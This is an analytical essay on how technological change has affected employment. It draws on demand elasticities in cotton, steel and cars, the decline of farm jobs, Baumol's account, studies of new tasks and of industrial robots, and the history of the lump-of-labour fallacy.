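Productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Although each yard took about a thirtieth of the labour it had before, the total labour that went into cloth grew at least threefold.

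Bessen estimated the elasticities by fitting a demand curve to consumption per person in three industries. The productivity figures come from a longer version of the study, *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*.

| | Cotton textiles | Steel | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation that set off rapid growth | Power loom, 1814 | Bessemer process, 1856 | Ford's assembly line, 1913 |
| Early elasticity | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
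| Late elasticity | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |
| Productivity growth a year | 2.9 percent (1820–1995) | 2.4 percent (1860–1982) | 1.4 percent (1910–2007) |

Employment in textiles, steel and cars grew for decades and then fell, though it peaked nearly a century later in cars than in textiles. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steelmaking. Imports account for some of this, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

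Bessen calls his elasticity estimates very rough, but the early figure for cotton has some independent support, since the economic historian Robert Zevin had earlier guessed about 2.5. Zevin put more weight than Bessen on the growing population of the American West, and cheaper cloth and population growth surely both raised demand.

Bessen's fitted curve for cotton levels off at about 133 yards per person a year, but the elasticity falls to one at only about 32 yards. Beyond that point, further productivity gains reduce the number of workers needed per customer, even though people at 32 yards still want four times as much cloth as they are buying. Mill employment could then keep growing only if the number of customers did. Bessen does not draw out this implication, and the exact figure depends on the shape of curve he chose, but it suggests that a large unmet demand is not enough to guarantee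 new jobs.

### Engel's law and the demand for food

Food differs from cloth because even poor people buy most of the food they need before they buy much else. This helps explain why households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food as they grow richer, a pattern known as Engel's law after the German statistician Ernst Engel, who published it in 1857. Dennis and İşcan (2007) note in *Accounting for Structural Change* that the economist Hendrik Houthakker thought it "probably the best established" of all regularities in economic data.

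Richer households spend more on food, but it takes up a smaller share of their income. In 2024 the poorest fifth of American households spent an average of $5,498 on food, or 33 percent of their income before tax, while the richest fifth spent $16,989, or 6.4 percent, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Prices and Spending* (2026). In other words, the income elasticity of food, the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by one percent, is below one.

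The USDA's recent international estimates come from Zereyesus, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *International Income and Price Elasticity Estimates*, who compared household spending and prices across 176 economies in 2017. On average they found an income elasticity of 0.62 and a price elasticity of 0.51, the lowest price elasticity of the twelve kinds of spending they studied. They also split the economies into three groups by income per person relative to the US:

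| Economies | Food's share of spending | Income elasticity | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 35.5 percent | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Middle-income | 16.2 percent | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| High-income | 9.5 percent | −0.09 | −0.37 |

The last price elasticity cannot be right, since it would mean that people in rich countries buy less food when it gets cheaper. The method probably produced this error, because it divides an estimated coefficient by food's share of spending, which magnifies any error where that share is small. The average is also uncertain, since in a second model that Zereyesus and colleagues tried, the income elasticity was 0.41 and the price elasticity was statistically insignificant. Comparing countries in a single year is also an imperfect guide to how one country changes over two centuries. Still, both models put the income elasticity well below one, and neither gives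 evidence that demand for food as a whole is elastic, even in poor countries.

If the average elasticity of 0.51 applied to farmers' own prices, doubling farm productivity would cut farm employment by about 29 percent. In a rich country today the cut would be much deeper, because farm prices make up so little of what people pay for food. Of each dollar that Americans spent on domestically produced food in 2024, growing crops accounted for 2.5 cents and raising livestock for 3.3 cents, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. The rest went mostly to processors, shops and restaurants. Halving the farm part would lower the final price by about 3 percent. At an elasticity of 0.51, people would then buy about 1.5 percent more food, and farms would need only about half as many workers to supply it. In 1850, when families bought flour rather than ready meals, a fall in farm prices must have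 affected what they paid much more directly.

The history of American farming fits inelastic demand. Gardner (2006), in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*, reports that American farms came to produce seven times their 1900 output with a third of the labour. (The employment series used above would put the labour nearer a fifth.) On his figures, output per worker rose about twentyfold while output rose only sevenfold. In cotton textiles a century earlier, purchases had grown three times as much as productivity.

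In *Engel versus Baumol*, Dennis and Iscan (2009) attribute almost all of the move off the farms to Engel's law until the 1950s, after which farming's faster productivity growth also became important. They add in their 2007 working paper that productivity grew faster outside farming during the nineteenth century, which slowed the move.

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke looked at the same gap in productivity growth and concluded that it pulled workers into other jobs. The disagreement again depends on elasticity. If people buy many more manufactured goods when prices fall, a manufacturing sector that improves quickly hires workers, and if they don't, it needs fewer. Bessen's early elasticities for cotton and steel favour the pull explanation in those two industries, but he picked leading industries, so his results cannot settle the question for manufacturing as a whole. Part of the disagreement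 may also be about how to classify the effects of growth, since better factories made people richer, and Dennis and Iscan would attribute the resulting shift away from food to Engel's law.

### What delayed the fall in farm jobs

Farm employment grew until about 1910 because total demand for food depends on more than its price. With a price elasticity of demand of around a half, rising productivity alone should have reduced farm employment from the start.

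The largest cause was population growth. The number of Americans rose from about 17 million in 1840 to 92 million in 1910, while the number of people per farm worker rose from 4.4 to 7.8. If the population had stayed at 17 million, that change in the ratio would have reduced the number of farm workers needed from 3.9 million to about 2.2 million. Instead, population growth more than offset the steep fall in the number of farm workers needed per person.

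Exports also helped. A farmer who sells abroad can win customers from foreign farmers by cutting prices, even if people eat no more than before, so one country's farms can face elastic demand even though total demand for food is inelastic. Lipsey's *US Foreign Trade and the Balance of Payments, 1800-1913* finds that farm and other resource products dominated American exports long after most workers had left farming. America's main trading partners moved out of farming faster, partly because America kept adding farmland while transport became cheaper. Some of the jobs America gained through exports were lost by farm workers elsewhere, as in Britain.

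Cheaper cloth did create farm work in cotton, the main farm export before the Civil War. The mills needed far more cotton each decade, and no machine could pick it. Much of that work was forced on enslaved people, who grew most of the crop until the war.

Richer diets also added work. Zereyesus and colleagues found that when people spend more on food overall, their spending on meat, dairy products, eggs and fruit rises more than in proportion, while their spending on bread and cereals rises less than in proportion. Producing meat and milk takes land and labour to grow the feed as well as to look after the animals. Dairy products earned American farmers somewhat less than wheat shortly after the Civil War, but three to four times as much by the mid-1930s.

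These causes could offset only a limited amount of productivity growth. According to Dennis and İşcan, farm productivity began in about 1937 to grow faster than productivity in the rest of the economy. Between 1940 and 1970 the number of farm workers fell by almost two thirds, even though there were many more people to feed.

### Where the formula can fail

The formula assumes that producers pass on all their savings in lower prices. Bessen tested this by checking whether output per hour moved in line with wages divided by prices. The correlation was 0.98 in both textiles and steel, though in steel it held only until 1974, after which steel prices rose faster than wages for several years. He had no suitable price series for cars.

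Over shorter periods, firms pass on only part of a change in costs. Bräuning, Fillat and Joaquim, in *Cost-Price Relationships in a Concentrated Economy*, estimate that about 70 percent of a change in costs shows up in American prices after one quarter. If the figure stayed at 70 percent, employment would grow by 0.7ε − 1 percent for each one percent rise in productivity, and the elasticity of demand, ε, would have to exceed about 1.43 for jobs to increase. At an elasticity of 1.5, doubling productivity would raise employment by under 4 percent, compared with 41 percent under full competition. Bessen's correlations suggest that over decades competition passes most of the change in costs on to prices, at least in industries like textiles.

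The formula has a more serious problem when a machine does the whole job. In the formula, better technology multiplies what each worker produces, so more sales always mean more work for people. If the machine needs no worker, extra demand only leads to more machines. Bessen argues that this has been very rare. He traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. He also limits his forecasts to ten or twenty years, partly because AI may later replace people completely in many more occupations.

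In a simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI systems compete with people for entire positions. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's formula gives job growth, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. At an elasticity of 4, it rises by only 0.7 points, because firms expand enough to take on the AI systems and keep their human staff. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the simulation shows that an elasticity above one is not always enough for jobs to grow. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) accordingly gives two conditions for an occupation to grow: demand must respond strongly to price, and technology must not easily substitute for the worker.

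Economists usually learn an elasticity after the fact. Bessen estimated cotton's elasticity in 1810 from a curve fitted to data that run up to 1995. The curve fits very well, but it has three adjustable numbers, and fitting a smooth rise that levels off is much easier than predicting where it will level off. A mill owner in 1814 who saw that people had few clothes could not have known how many they would eventually want.

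Bessen suggests looking at how demand in the same industry has responded to computer automation over recent decades, because elasticities rarely change quickly. That seems reasonable for existing services, though if costs fall rapidly, unmet demand could run out sooner than the past record suggests. New products have no such record, and he concedes that past predictions of technological unemployment reliably missed the major new sources of demand.

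## Where did the other jobs come from?

Bessen's formula covers a single industry and does not explain what happens to the workers that industry no longer needs. A hypothetical economy with two industries shows why there can be work for them elsewhere, and how many conditions must be met before they get it.

### An economy of 100 workers

In this economy 100 people work, and each eats one unit of food a day, however rich they become. Everyone earns $10 a day, and the price of anything is the cost of the labour in it. At first a farmer grows 1.25 units a day, so feeding everyone takes 80 farmers, and a unit of food costs $8, or 80 percent of a day's pay. Each person spends the remaining $2 on other things, say shirts, which adds up to $200 a day, enough to pay 20 shirtmakers. Machines then raise a farmer's output to 5 units a day.

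| | 1.25 units per farmer | 5 units per farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers needed | 80 | 20 |
| Price of a unit of food | $8 | $2 |
| Food's share of income | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Total spending on shirts | $200 | $800 |
| Shirtmakers | 20 | 80 |

The $600 that people no longer spend on food pays the wages of exactly 60 more shirtmakers. The numbers match because the machines are free and farm wages are the only cost of food, so customers save what 60 farmhands used to earn.

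But if the farms dismiss the 60 hands before anyone else hires them, only the 40 people still employed have an income, which totals $400. If they feed the other 60, who may be their relatives, they spend $200 on food and have $200 left for shirts. That is enough to pay the 20 farmers and 20 shirtmakers already at work, but it creates no demand for more shirts. The economy can therefore stay at 40 jobs, even though it could also sustain 100. Mechanisation leaves it able to generate enough income to employ everyone, but only if somebody hires first, such as a shirtmaker who borrows to pay new hands because she expects to sell more. Where labour pull drew workers off the farms, as it mostly did in America before the First World War, this problem hardly arose, because the new employers were already hiring.

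The example also assumes that people spend everything they earn. If each of the 100 workers hides $1 a day under the mattress, ten shirtmakers lose their jobs, and then a few more do when those ten spend less. Saving doesn't eliminate jobs when someone borrows the money to build a house or a factory, but too few people borrow in a slump like the Great Depression.

Wages may also fail to adjust. A farmhand who has never sewn might make only 70 percent as many shirts as an experienced worker, so his work is worth $7 a day to an employer. Nobody will hire him if the wage is fixed at $10. If it can fall to $7, he can get a job by taking a 30 percent pay cut. Since food now costs $2, he still has $5 left over, compared with $2 when he was farming.

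Or the shirts may be made in a city 300 miles away, so the city has vacancies while the farm county has unemployment. A nineteen-year-old may well move, but a fifty-five-year-old who can't sell their house may not.

The last assumption is that making shirts requires human workers. If a machine can do a shirtmaker's work for $4 a day, the money customers save on food and spend on shirts goes to the owners and builders of sewing machines, and a person can compete only by accepting $4 a day. The mechanisation of farming hardly tested this assumption, because a tractor could not sew, teach or keep accounts, but for AI this assumption matters more than the others.

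### Why workers gather where productivity grows slowly

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why labour tends to shift into the industries where productivity grows least. His best-known example was a string quartet, which still needs four players and takes as long to play as it did when the composer wrote it.

Suppose that of the 80 people outside farming, 40 make shirts and 40 teach, and people always want shirts and lessons in the same proportion. Output per shirtmaker then doubles. The economy settles with about 27 shirtmakers and 53 teachers, and people have a third more of both shirts and lessons. A lesson now costs twice as many shirts, because schools have to pay teachers what they could earn making shirts. Teaching gains 13 workers even though output per teacher hasn't changed. The result would be different if customers bought vastly more shirts when shirts got cheaper,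 as they did with cotton cloth in the early nineteenth century.

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, sorted American workers from 1880 to 2024 into six broad kinds of occupation. In their data, farming had a little over 40 percent of workers in 1880, a lower share than Lebergott's because they counted only people aged 18 to 64. Blue-collar work, which includes factory work, construction, transport and repair, also had about 40 percent in 1880 and kept roughly that share until 1960. The workforce more than quadrupled in those years, which implies that blue-collar jobs rose from about 7 million to about 30 million. But most of the share that farming lost went to offices, shops, services and the professions, so the usual story of farmhands becoming factory hands is incomplete.

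In preliminary results on the careers of individual Americans, Gaggl and Gray find that the spread of electricity replaced jobs on average, but also caused people to move from farms to factories and lifted farm workers up the earnings distribution.

Clerical work grew rapidly between 1940 and 1970, while farm jobs were still disappearing and manual work was shifting from the railways to production. After 1970 blue-collar work shrank too, to 20 percent of jobs by 2010. Professional jobs, in which Deming and colleagues include managers, engineers, teachers and doctors, grew from under 10 percent of jobs in 1880 to about 45 percent in 2024. Liu, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, also find that technology raised demand for better-paid occupations that require more education throughout the twentieth century.

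The timing fits Baumol's account fairly well. Deming and colleagues show that in the 1950s and 1960s productivity grew no faster in manufacturing than in the rest of the non-farm economy, and blue-collar work held its share of jobs. From 1970 to the early 2000s productivity grew faster in manufacturing, and blue-collar work declined in almost exactly those years. Import competition also grew late in that period, so productivity growth cannot explain all of the decline.

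An industry that absorbs workers in one period can lose them in the next. The share of workers in secretarial and back-office jobs has fallen by more than half since 1990. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while labour productivity grew faster in retail than in other sectors. In Baumol's account, these jobs were safe only while machines did little to speed them up.

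### Displacement and new tasks

In Baumol's account, workers move between kinds of work that already exist. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, that technology can change. Automation moves a task from people to machines (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Other innovations create new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings labour back into production (the reinstatement effect).

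Cash machines are a common example of the productivity effect. According to Quartz, the number of tellers in an average urban bank branch in America fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened 43 percent more of them in urban areas. Together, the two figures imply about 7 percent fewer tellers, so the new branches made up for most of the loss.

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If a machine does the work of a $10-a-day farmhand for $2, people have $8 to spend on something else. If the machine does it for $9.50, the farmhand loses just as much, but people have only 50 cents more to spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", which are barely better than the workers they replace. They give automated customer service as an example. Another example,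 from Quartz, is supermarket self-checkouts, which mostly transfer the cashier's work to the shopper.

By the same logic, automation is better for labour demand where workers are scarce and expensive. American farmers often bought tractors because they could not find hired help, so the tractor was one of the more favourable cases.

Between about 1850 and 1870 labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent, which Acemoglu and Restrepo read as a sign that horse-drawn machines were displacing workers. Those decades also included the Civil War and the end of slavery, which changed who received wages, so machines probably do not explain the whole fall. Meanwhile the economy was shifting towards industry, where labour's share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. Workers therefore received more of each dollar of output that moved from farms to industry, and industry also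 created new jobs for machinists, clerks and managers.

They have yearly estimates for the period since the Second World War. The table gives effects on the wage bill per person, meaning the total private employers pay for labour divided by the population. The wage bill can change because of wages as well as the number of jobs.

| Percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
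| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth of the wage bill per person | +2.5 | +1.33 |

Before 1987 new tasks almost exactly offset displacement, and pay grew in line with productivity. Since then displacement has been twice as strong as the creation of new tasks, and by 2017 the gap had reduced labour demand by about 10 percent. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo find nothing since 1987 to match the new work that accompanied the mechanisation of farming.

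They inferred new tasks from changes in labour's share of each industry's income rather than observing them directly. After removing what changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain, they counted any remaining fall as displacement by automation and any remaining rise as new tasks. Higher pay won by a stronger union would therefore be counted as new tasks, and a firm's increased power to raise its prices would be counted as automation. The estimates are consistent with separate measures of automation and new job titles across industries, so their direction is probably right, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

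### Counting new kinds of work

A more direct method is to look for jobs that nobody had before. The US Census Bureau asks people to write in their job title, and its clerks sort the answers using an index of about 35,000 titles. The Bureau may add a title if clerks keep seeing it in the answers but can't find it in the index. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. The index lags behind events. Orville and Wilbur Wright had already told the 1910 census that they were aeroplane inventors.

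They estimated that roughly 60 percent of Americans in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. This figure is one of the most quoted in the debate about automation, often in a stronger form. For example, a 2024 chart from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo is titled *60% of today’s workers are employed in occupations that didn’t exist*, although the estimate was about job titles, not occupations. Most new titles are specialities within older occupations. People were paid to paint nails long before "technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000, and sommeliers were working long before their title was added in 2010.

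The figure is also estimated from job titles, because the Census Bureau does not publish the number of workers with each title. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 are new, the method assumes that 5 percent of its workers do new work. This would be much too high if the new titles had far fewer workers each than the old ones.

In 2026 the same economists checked the older method against confidential survey records of what people had written. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, while the older method gives about one in three for the same workers. Reducing the 60 percent in proportion would leave about a third of workers in jobs that are new since 1940. That probably goes too far, since the older job titles have had more time to gain workers and the direct count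 was deliberately cautious, but the true share is likely to be well below 60 percent.

Even the lower figure is a lot of new work. In the direct count, 7.2 percent of workers in 1950 were in jobs introduced since 1930, about the same number of percentage points per decade as in the recent data. On this measure, the creation of new work has not obviously slowed, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates suggest that it has weakened. Both could be right if today's new jobs do less to raise labour's share of income, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

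Only about a third of the people in new work today have job titles linked to new technology, down from nearly half in 1950. The rest have jobs like conference planner and drama therapist, which arose more from changing tastes and higher incomes. This is roughly what we would expect from the economy of 100 workers, since people who spend less on food can spend more on other things.

New jobs don't seem to come from the machines that replace workers. In the 2024 study, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of each occupation. Some patents resembled the tasks workers did, such as one for a wash-and-wear coat, which saves work for laundries. Others resembled what an occupation produced, such as a method for strengthening fingernails. New job titles appeared where there were many patents of the second kind, but patents of the first kind did not predict them.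 An economy could therefore have a lot of automation and little new work if inventors concentrated on replacing labour.

New jobs also tend to go to different people. Workers under 30, city dwellers and graduates are more likely to hold them, even within the same occupation, so a displaced fifty-year-old without a degree is among the least likely to get one. Between 1940 and 1980, many new jobs were mid-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, they have mostly been well-paid professional jobs and, for people without a degree, low-paid service jobs. New jobs pay about 2 percent more than older ones done by similar people in the same occupation, industry and county.

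### Shorter hours and more women in paid work

People took part of the gain from higher productivity as time off. American factory workers typically worked about 60 hours a week in 1900, while employed Americans now average about 38, counting part-timers. Over the same period the share of the population with paid work rose.

| | 1900 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers per 100 people of all ages | 38 | 47 |
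| Weekly hours per worker | About 60 | About 38 |
| Weekly hours of paid work per person | About 23 | About 18 |

The average American, counting children and the retired, therefore does about a fifth less paid work than in 1900. The comparison is rough, because farm hours in 1900 varied with the season and nobody recorded them well. It also leaves out paid holidays, which would make the fall larger.

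In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation. According to Deming and colleagues, it recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support American workers as automation spread. But the employment rate rose from about 56 percent in 1964 to 64 percent in 2000, and it was still 60 percent in 2024. Women account for the increase. The share of women working or looking for work rose from about a third in 1948 to about 57 percent in 2024, while the share of men fell from 87 to 68 percent.

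Some of these women's jobs, such as cooking, laundry work and childminding, replaced unpaid housework, which employment figures leave out. Cheap factory goods and labour-saving machines at home helped to free women's time, and families then paid for some of the housework women used to do unpaid. Because this accounts for part of the growth in jobs since people left farming, the employment rate overstates how much more Americans work.

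Since 2000 the trend has turned slightly downwards. The population grew by about 20 percent, but total hours worked grew by only about 16 percent, because a slightly smaller share of people were in the labour force and those who worked had slightly shorter hours. An ageing population would have this effect even without automation.

### What industrial robots did

The most important contrary evidence comes from industrial robots, reprogrammable machines that weld, paint or assemble without an operator. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. They could not count the robots in each area, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and how fast those industries had adopted robots in Europe. Using European adoption helps to avoid blaming robots for problems specific to American industries.

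In the areas that had robots, the income freed by automation did not create other jobs to replace those lost. One more robot per thousand workers lowered a local area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and its wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area that had no robots. The losses spread to construction, shops and personal services, apparently because people who had lost factory wages spent less nearby.

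Much of that income went elsewhere, since cheaper cars benefit buyers all over the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to allow for this, and estimated a national loss of 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42 percent of wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot. Unlike the local figure, the national one depends on the model. MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs, or about 0.3 percent of American employment in 2000.

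The local result is fairly solid. Areas that later got many robots had not been doing worse than other areas between 1970 and 1990, and the result does not depend on the car industry, which uses the most robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such losses from computers or other machinery.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Each robot removed about 1.7 factory jobs and added about 2 jobs outside manufacturing, leaving total employment roughly unchanged. The estimate of the total effect is imprecise, as the narrower of the study's two margins of error runs from a loss of about two jobs per robot to a gain of two and a half, and the other is roughly twice as wide. With either margin, the result differs clearly from the six local jobs lost per robot in America.

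German labour institutions probably explain part of the difference. Dismissing workers is expensive in Germany, and robots there made factory workers more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better-paid role. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, gives much of the credit to unions and works councils. Dauth and colleagues found that factory losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which supports this. But strong unions are a better explanation for the smaller losses in factories than for the job growth in services.

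Nearly all the new service jobs were in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. Factories with robots may have grown and bought more from local suppliers. Dauth and colleagues mention that some of the change may also be outsourcing. If a carmaker moves a security guard to a contractor, the figures show a lost factory job and a new service job, even though the guard does the same work in the same place. The German offset is smaller than it looks to the extent that such outsourcing took place.

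The gains in service jobs were mainly in places where car plants used robots. Germany exports many of its cars, so lower costs can win customers abroad, much as cheap American wheat once did. Elsewhere the benefit from robots may have been too small to create much other work. Schneider's *Do robots boost productivity?* (2025) combined more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found at best a small gain in productivity. It also found strong signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. If that is right, many robots are close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so technologies", and the American losses are less surprising.

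Robots barely changed the average earnings of German factory workers, but those who had to leave their plant lost a good deal of income and did not easily recover it. Most of the adjustment happened because factories hired fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. American farm employment had shrunk in a similar way, as fewer children took over the family farm.

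## What is the lump-of-labour fallacy, and what does exposing it prove?

Acemoglu and Restrepo counted the jobs that disappeared where American firms installed robots, so their result does not depend on any view of how much work an economy contains. Forecasters have no such count. When they predict that machines will cause lasting unemployment, critics often accuse them, as George does in his essay, of assuming a fixed amount of work. Some do, but many worries about automation don't need that assumption.

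### The hidden premise

In its simplest form the fallacy is an argument with one step missing:

1. With a new machine, 70 people can produce what used to take 100.
2. So the economy will have 30 fewer jobs for good.

The second line follows only if total output stays the same. Employment equals output divided by output per worker, as in Bessen's formula for a single industry. A machine raises output per worker, but it can also raise output by making goods cheaper.

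In 1986 the British economist Richard Layard called the missing step the "lump of output" fallacy, in a passage that Sandwichman's *If There Is Any Such Thing* reproduces. "The one fatal heresy in economic analysis is to take output as given," he wrote. Anyone who says that higher productivity or a larger population causes unemployment must therefore explain what determines output and why it will not grow.

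Optimists who predict that displaced workers will find other jobs also have to explain why output will grow enough, because employment recovers only if output grows as fast as output per worker.

Layard did have a theory of output. Tom Walker's *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* reports that Layard and two colleagues argued in 1991 that shorter working hours might at first reduce unemployment, but only by raising inflation. They reasoned that a government willing to accept the inflation could create the jobs by expanding output instead, while an unwilling one would let unemployment rise again, leaving the country with less output and no extra jobs. Economists can test and dispute that theory, so it is a much better argument than simply calling the case for shorter hours a fallacy.

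### From cotton riots to the eight-hour day

The idea is more than a century older than its name. In 1780, after riots against cotton-spinning machines, a pamphleteer who signed himself "A Friend of the Poor", probably Dorning Rasbotham, set out what he took to be the workers' reasoning: there was "a certain quantity of labour to be performed", so if machines did a quarter of it, the people who had done that quarter would lose work or wages. He replied that trade "is not hemmed in by great walls", because cheaper goods attract new customers.

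Angry Bear's *A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed*, a blog essay on the history of the phrase, also traces a serious defence of the idea. Thomas Chalmers, a Scottish church leader and political economist, wrote in the *Edinburgh Review* of May 1820 that there is "a certain quantity of work to be done", and that cheaper labour alone would not increase it by much. He used the word "elasticity" in claiming that demand for labour responds weakly to its price. This may be wrong for a whole economy, but it is a factual claim rather than a fallacy. It can be nearly right for a single industry, as it was for American farming, where cheaper food did not lead people to eat much more.

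David Schloss, an investigator of British working conditions, named the fallacy in an 1891 article on why workers disliked piece work, or pay by the item. He described a dockyard worker who made about twice as many washers after switching to piece work. The man told a visitor he knew he was doing wrong, because he was taking away another man's work. Schloss used the name "the theory of the Lump of Labour" for the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so each worker should do less and leave more for the others. By the same reasoning, he wrote, farmers should give up steam ploughs for iron ones, and iron ploughs for wooden ones.

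Workers already used the phrase in another sense. In an 1843 novel cited in Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater*, a "lump o' labour" is a stretch of hard work that deserves a fair reward.

Schloss thought an eight-hour day highly desirable but expressly kept the length of the working day out of his argument. Others soon brought it in. In his 1894 book on the eight-hour day, John Rae also supported the measure but denied that it would cure unemployment, mainly because he expected rested workers to produce as much in eight hours as they had in a longer day, so employers would not need more workers. He also attacked the "economic fallacy" that restricting production creates jobs. Walker finds that in the early 1900s this attack appealed to employers' associations and newspaper editorialists, who used it against the shorter day Rae had supported.

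Economists have since made the same charge against people who want older workers to retire early to make room for the young, and against people who fear that immigrants or machines take jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model*, a 2020 teaching article, uses American farming as its main historical example. It also argues that immigrants spend their wages, which creates demand for other people's work. Economists can test this claim using cases where the number of workers changed suddenly.

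### Did workers believe it?

Walker thinks the fallacy is largely an invention of the people who claim to refute it. He reports that advocates of shorter hours have for more than a century denied assuming a fixed amount of work, and that economists who accuse them of it rarely quote anyone. A 1996 study of shorter hours in Germany, for example, opens by attributing the fallacy to a "wide-spread popular belief" but names no one who holds it. Walker also found three economics dictionaries that define the fallacy in the same way but give different reasons why it is wrong. In one, the reason is that it ignores wages, in another that it ignores government policy, and in the third that it ignores new wants and industries.

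Campaigners had other reasons for wanting a shorter day. Sidney Webb and Harold Cox wrote in *The Eight Hours Day* (1891) that the movement's real force was a longing for "a brighter, fuller life". In 1909 the economist Sydney Chapman argued that long hours tire people, so a shorter day can raise their hourly output. But a single employer has little reason to shorten the day, because a rival can offer slightly higher pay and hire away the rested workers.

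Walker used Chapman's theory to estimate how many jobs shorter hours might create. If full-time workers went from 42 hours a week to 37.8, their hourly output would rise by 4.9 percent, so each would produce 5.6 percent less in total. Keeping total output the same would then take 5.9 percent more full-time workers. This calculation starts by holding output constant, which Layard forbids. But Walker argues that output need not fall, because he expects hourly labour costs to rise by only 1.2 percent, much less than hourly output. His argument is therefore not an example of the fallacy. It does depend on 1962 estimates of fatigue, and he concedes that employers would face the costs before they saw the gains.

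The best reply to Walker is that some workers did make the argument economists attribute to them. The economist Charles Beardsley, quoted in Angry Bear's *The theory that wages depend entirely on the efficiency of labor*, wrote in 1895 of working men's well-known argument that the eight-hour day would raise wages and absorb the unemployed. In the 1860s the Bradford lodge of a labourers' union had a rule against doing double work, on the ground that it left other members without any.

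The clearest evidence comes from Edward Arnos, a doctoral student who published a study of Chicago's carpenters' unions in 1916. One official told him that the carpenters should ask for 70 cents an hour instead of 65, because there was "a certain amount of work to be done" and they could get the higher rate for it. Walker himself drew attention to this passage on the blog where he writes as Sandwichman.

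But the official was talking about carpentry in Chicago. He reasoned that nobody would live in a tent because carpenters were expensive, or in two houses because they were cheap. A unionist who argued that men bought hats out of custom, not because of the price, admitted that he would buy a car if the price fell to $100, and reluctantly conceded that this would make work for mechanics. Arnos concluded that the carpenters were right about goods with inelastic demand and their employers about goods with elastic demand. That seems fair, and it puts the carpenters' view close to Chalmers's.

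Workers in a trade can also gain from restricting its output even if they hold no false belief about the economy. The economist Philip Wicksteed pointed out in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* that each group of workers does best when its own product is scarce and everything else is plentiful. If every trade restricts its output, all of them are poorer, but a single carpenter can't prevent that by working faster.

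Walker's evidence is therefore good evidence against the claim that supporters of shorter hours must believe in a fixed amount of work, but it is weaker as a defence of every argument about machines and jobs. Someone who concludes that the country will have nine fewer jobs because a machine does the work of ten people is assuming that the amount of work is fixed, even if they have never thought about it. An economist who accuses someone of the fallacy should be able to point to that step in what the person wrote.

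### Worries that do not need a fixed amount of work

| Worry | Does it need a fixed amount of work? | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will do a quarter of today's work, so a quarter of all jobs will go for good | Yes | |
| Jobs in one industry will fall | No | Customers who buy only a little more when the price falls |
| Displaced workers will be unemployed for years | No | Machines that spread faster than people can retrain or move |
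| Wages will fall | No | An extra worker who adds less to output than before |
| Machines will do the new work too | No | Machines that are cheaper than people at the new tasks |

Keynes's technological unemployment and most of Amodei's warning, which is about the speed of the change, belong in the third row and are not cases of the fallacy.

The row on wages is the least obvious. Employers decide what to pay by how much one more worker would add to output, and this can fall even when a machine raises average output per worker. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and an eleventh would add 8 yards. With new machines the ten make 200 yards, but the machines need so little attention that an eleventh would add only 3. Average output has doubled, but the most it is worth paying another weaver has fallen by more than half, even if the price of cloth does not fall.

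British cotton workers went through both a good and a bad episode of mechanisation within about forty years, starting with spinning. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. This put many hand spinners out of work, but it also produced a large supply of cheap yarn that needed weaving. Many former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn, could be done at home, and paid very well for about twenty years.

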